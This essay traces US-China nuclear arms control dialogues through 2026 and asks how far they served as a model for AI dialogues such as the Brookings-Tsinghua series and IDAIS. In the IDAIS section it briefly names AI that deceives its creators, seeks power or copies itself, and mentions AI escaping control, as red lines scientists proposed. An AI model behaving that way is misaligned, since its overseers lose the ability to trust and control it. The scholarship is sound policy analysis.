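American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, for the first time since a 2018 meeting in Beijing. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the Americans asked for more openness about China's arsenal and for practical steps to reduce risks, including in space. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary focused on broader subjects such as non-proliferation and export controls. The two sides announced no results and no date for another round.

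China suspended these official talks in July 2024, four years after the American side had ended the unofficial series. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman blamed continuing US arms sales to Taiwan, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The United States had announced four packages since the November meeting, worth about $1 billion in total. In 2008, too, a single official meeting was followed by an arms sale and a suspension. But the arms sales may not have been the only reason in 2024. In May, before the two largest of that year's packages, a senior US official had told Congress that China had not responded to the American proposals on reducing risk.

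### The Shanghai meeting and its assurance

Unofficial nuclear talks had resumed in the meantime. Santoro organised a two-day Track II meeting in a Shanghai hotel in March 2024. Reuters made it public three months later in a report that Dawn published as *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024). The meeting was much smaller than the old Beijing rounds. About half a dozen Americans met Chinese scholars and analysts, including several former PLA officers. The State Department knew of the meeting but did not take part, and said such talks could not replace formal negotiations.

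The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win such a war without nuclear weapons. News reports treated this as an assurance that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but it is a weak one because the Chinese did not say what China would do if it were losing. The Pentagon had concluded the previous October that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat threatened Communist Party rule.

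The Chinese also said that no first use still stood, that they did not want parity and that nothing had changed. They were more forthcoming in July 2025, at a Track II meeting organised by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, writes that they explained that people in China now considered the existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence. The American delegation briefed two State Department offices when it got home.

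### Narrower talks on accidents and theft

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has helped build a more regular series of meetings on the narrower subject of "fail-safe" reviews. In these reviews, a country examines its own nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. A government can carry out such a review without negotiating or sharing the results, which avoids the argument over transparency that did much to block official talks.

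The first meeting took place in October 2024. Serving Chinese officials attended the second, a year later in Beijing, and the participants wanted to raise the series to Track 1.5, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). The Chinese also invited American experts to an arms control forum run by China's defence ministry. At the third meeting, in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026, the participants worked on common principles for the reviews. NTI (2026) describes the Chinese participants there as experts and former officials, so the series does not seem to have moved to Track 1.5 yet.

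NTI also co-organises a separate Track II dialogue on protecting nuclear material and facilities. It began in 2018, the same year the main Beijing round fell through. Its most recent meeting was in July 2026, at a training centre in Beijing that the two countries built together. NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* (2026) reports that participants agreed there that nuclear facilities should be off limits to military strikes. The Chinese partner is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which also co-hosted the Hawaii meetings. So even at the low point of relations, some of the same people could keep talking about subjects less sensitive than China's own arsenal.

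### The leaders take up the subject

Nuclear weapons returned to the two presidents' agenda in 2026. Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May and had received a very positive response. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, notes that the Chinese foreign minister's account did not mention nuclear arms control. It instead announced an understanding on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House adopted nearly the same words. In September the two countries agreed to base this relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to *Flash* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Trump's first administration had dropped the term "strategic stability", but his second has adopted it in the broad Chinese sense.

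Officials have also been talking quietly about China's build-up and about an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed visits between weapons laboratories, which would have revived contact that collapsed in the 1990s. Senior Chinese officials denied this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The same month, officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York, in a forum that has convened irregularly since 2010.

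On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and President Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting arsenals. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The omission could be an opening, or it could just reflect a short speech. The association still counts November 2023 as the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control, because this year's quiet contacts took place on the sidelines of other gatherings.

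## How far did the nuclear dialogues serve as a model for AI dialogues?

The nuclear dialogues appear to have been a minor model at most. Organisers of AI talks took one documented lesson from them, about making a shared glossary, and otherwise looked mainly to Cold War contacts between Americans and Soviets. One of the two AI dialogues discussed here began in 2019, the year of the last nuclear meeting in Hawaii, and the other began in 2023.

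### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing started a Track II dialogue on AI in national security. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, paid for it, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary from spring 2024. The two teams wanted to find out how each country decides to use AI in its military systems and whether they could agree on limits.

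The AI dialogue met in what Brookings calls neutral countries, although the ninth meeting, in February 2024, was in Munich, and Germany is a US ally. Meeting in third countries still avoids one weakness of the nuclear series, which depended on a Chinese host getting permission for a large gathering in Beijing.

By 2024 the participants agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

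Like the nuclear specialists, the participants in the AI dialogue found that they needed a glossary. In Munich they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that the two governments had already published instead of trying to negotiate common ones. This leaves the disagreements in place, but nobody has to give up an official definition, so the glossary is less likely to meet the resistance that China's missile force put up to the nuclear one. Brookings does not mention the nuclear glossary as an inspiration, and any bilingual discussion of weapons would need a glossary.

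### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS is a more public series, built around scientists. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop its first meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, housed the Forum until the second half of 2024, according to its page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and ended with a statement calling for coordinated global action. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the magazine *Noema*, gives the venue as Bletchley Park, but FAR.AI's record and the statement's usual name, the Ditchley Statement, point to Ditchley. The confusion probably arose because the British government held its AI summit at Bletchley a few days later.

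The second meeting was in Beijing in March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as partner. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They proposed "red lines" under which nobody should build AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The announcement does not name the officials or mention any commitment from them.

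In Venice that September, the group turned the red lines into proposals for governments, which Gardels reprints at length. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross a red line, and the checks would become stricter as the system's abilities approached one. An international body would bring those authorities together and press states to adopt minimum measures such as registering advanced models. The scientists also wanted funding for independent research on safety and verification, eventually growing to a third of all spending on AI research and development. The series returned to China in 2025 with a meeting in Shanghai.

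### Which precedents did the organisers cite?

The Beijing statement said that coordination between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Gardels, writing in *Noema*, compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from East and West since 1957, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. The Berggruen Institute publishes *Noema* and also hosted the Venice meeting, so the comparison is not fully independent.

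David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, also draws on the Cold War. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he argues that Americans and Soviets managed to discuss vital security interests despite their rivalry. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui (Safe AI Forum), Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about American–Soviet cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. All of these precedents are used to show that rivals can cooperate, a much looser use of history than copying the design of a particular dialogue.

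The US–China nuclear talks appear in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers published in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting. Heide also co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The three researchers looked for past events that brought together people from countries with strained relations and aimed to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and a recent series of workshops on AI ethics.

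The US–China nuclear dialogues met both of Guest and colleagues' criteria for choosing cases, but they listed the dialogues in an appendix, under "Cases that we did not select", as an example that might be worth studying later. They preferred Pugwash partly because so much had been written about it. They acknowledged that Pugwash was decades old and had involved few Chinese participants, but suggested that the Cold War Soviet Union might be a better guide to today's China than Cold War China.

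That argument is reasonable as a comparison between two Cold War countries, but it does not count against a series that ran until 2019 and included serving Chinese officers. The researchers also thought little had been written about Track 1.5 diplomacy. Their only citation on the nuclear talks was Wheeler's 2014 study, although Roberts's collection and Santoro and Gromoll's review had both come out in 2020.

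Guest and colleagues drew on Wheeler only in a footnote. They noted that making a shared glossary seemed to have helped US–China nuclear cooperation, and pointed organisers to his advice on how to produce one. They also recommended a glossary for AI safety, partly because compiling it might itself build cooperation.

Heide's role makes it likely that the ideas in the guide influenced IDAIS, which had several features the guide recommended: unofficial participants with technical backgrounds, a focus on catastrophic risks, guests from third countries and a public statement at the end. The guide also suggested meeting on neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, but IDAIS held meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. However, even the matching advice came mostly from Pugwash and from handbooks on unofficial diplomacy.

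### How the designs compare

| | Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and organisers | DTRA paid; American and Chinese institutes organised | Two private institutions pay; a think tank and a university centre organise | The Safe AI Forum organises, with local partners |
| Serving officers and officials | Yes, in a private capacity | No | No, though scientists met Chinese officials separately in 2024 |
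| Main participants | Nuclear strategists, officers, diplomats | National security and technology experts, former officials | AI scientists and governance specialists |
| Publicity | Closed; summaries without speakers' names | Discreet; occasional public accounts and a glossary | Public statements; prominent participants named |
| Aim | Mutual understanding and, increasingly, official talks | Shared limits on military AI; support for official talks | Agreement on extreme risks and how to prevent them |

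Guest and colleagues advised organisers to find funding that neither country would regard as biased. Pugwash had lost credibility in the United States because one of its main donors, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, seemed too friendly to communism. The Pentagon did not meet that standard, but Chinese officers attended meetings it paid for over many years. Its funding became a problem mainly when the agency lost patience and withdrew it. Private funding protects the AI dialogues from losing government support in this way, although foundations change their priorities too. It also means that no government agency has paid for the results and wants to read them.

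The absence of serving officers weakens the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue more than it weakens IDAIS. Scientists can discuss how an AI system might escape control without officers present, but how an army will use AI in a crisis depends partly on the army itself. The Chinese participants in either dialogue may still have closer links to the state than the Americans do. Guest and colleagues expected this, and described the Beijing Academy of AI, the IDAIS partner, as a state-funded, quasi-government organisation.

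Unlike the nuclear meetings, which Santoro faulted for only diagnosing problems, IDAIS issues recommendations. However, its participants have an easier task. The guide advised organisers to choose people who want to solve the problem and will look beyond official positions. Such a group will reach a consensus more readily than American and Chinese officers arguing about Taiwan, but that consensus is weaker evidence of what either government would accept.

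AI developers or officials in one country may neglect safety because they assume their rivals will too. Guest and colleagues hoped that publishing a statement signed by experts from both countries would weaken that assumption, a purpose the nuclear talks did not share. They still recommended keeping who said what confidential, as the nuclear organisers did, so that participants could speak freely.

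### What is different about AI?

Governments own nuclear weapons, so an officer from China's missile force or a Pentagon official spoke as a member of an institution that controlled some of them. But as Edelman points out in the Brookings podcast, private companies largely invented AI, with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. Officials who agree on a safety measure must still get companies to carry it out, and may depend on those companies to explain whether it can work. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the prospects for AI talks in September 2026, therefore urged both governments to consult companies and scientists before they negotiate.

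Technical discussion can also spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, because explaining how to test or restrain a model may require explaining how it works. Guest and colleagues saw three possible harms: employers might refuse to let their researchers attend, development might accelerate and leave less time for safety work, and more organisations might learn to build dangerous systems. They did not think the added risk was large, because researchers who want to share such insights can already publish them, and those who want to keep secrets will be especially careful in front of a rival. They proposed safeguards such as keeping discussions conceptual and possibly leaving out people who work on the most advanced models, although the latter would exclude many of those who know the most about the risks.

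Fears of stolen secrets ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges in the 1990s. The later nuclear dialogues could mostly avoid this problem by discussing strategy, since a policy such as no first use can be explained without revealing warhead designs. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue can mostly avoid it too, because it deals with rules for military use of AI. The problem is harder for IDAIS to avoid because its subject is the technology itself.

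The guide also advised organisers not to dwell on military uses of AI, since they encourage people to think about winning. Brookings and Tsinghua had chosen that subject for their dialogue. In this respect their dialogue is closer to the nuclear series, whether or not its organisers intended it to be.

### Did unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

Official AI talks came much sooner than official nuclear talks had. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed a government dialogue on AI on 15 November 2023, four years after Brookings and Tsinghua started theirs. Brookings writes that the two teams worked discreetly, in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. This shows the teams' intent, but not that they influenced the decision. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had also discussed AI risks with Xi that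 year, so there was more than one unofficial channel to the top leadership.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre and takes part in its AI dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast. Despite five years of unofficial discussion, the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. Shortly before the meeting, the Brookings team had published a list of subjects for officials to take up, including human control of military AI and attacks on critical infrastructure.

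There is a better case that dialogue influenced the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants had reached almost the same position by that spring, but this does not prove that they were the source. The Pentagon had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear review, so the American side did not need persuading. If the dialogue made a difference, it probably helped to show that Beijing might agree, though no published evidence confirms this.

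Such evidence may never appear. Edelman says in the Brookings podcast that Track II lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Officials can therefore adopt a proposal without admitting where they found it. For the same reason, organisers can claim influence with little risk of being proved wrong.

There were no further official AI dialogues for two years, while the unofficial ones multiplied. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy cited by Kimmel, counted 12 between China and the West. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. This was a modest finding, since the agreement was only on paper, but it gave organisers a list of possible topics. Kimmel later used some of these topics in a poll of seven former US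 officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial AI talks.

The respondents rated twelve topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll covered only thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, so it cannot show how common these views are. But it suggests that unofficial participants may be poor judges of what governments will accept, as the Chinese experts were about official nuclear talks in 2013.

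Trump and Xi agreed to resume the official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Tsinghua CISS, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, 2026). When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York that September, US officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Days later, during Xi's visit to the White House, the presidents agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

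The US and Chinese governments were using different names for their AI dialogue before it had met. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November. It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry still called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports.

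The idea of an incident channel had circulated in unofficial work for some time. In Venice two years earlier, the IDAIS scientists had called for incident reporting. Godek and Elmgren (2026) published a detailed proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, in the same month as the agreement. They modeled it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They concluded from it that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. Because the maritime agreement is official, it is a more natural precedent for a government channel than the unofficial nuclear series. There is no public evidence that either proposal prompted the American one.

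A channel can also go unused. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to use an existing military hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Lonergan calls the new arrangements confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding) because they include no verification or enforcement.

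Participants in the unofficial dialogues were at least close to the preparations for the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, interviewed core Track II participants and a person involved in the Chinese negotiations for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the talks would cover. The account expected the two sides to work on a common classification of AI risks and on which incidents each must report, and how quickly. At a Brookings event in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan stressed that official talks were still needed because they gave Chinese participants a "green light from the top", China Daily reported.

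It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

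Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants had endorsed human oversight of AI-enabled weapons more than two years earlier, but by 2026 the principle was so common that the presidents' support for it in Shenzhen is little evidence of where they got it.
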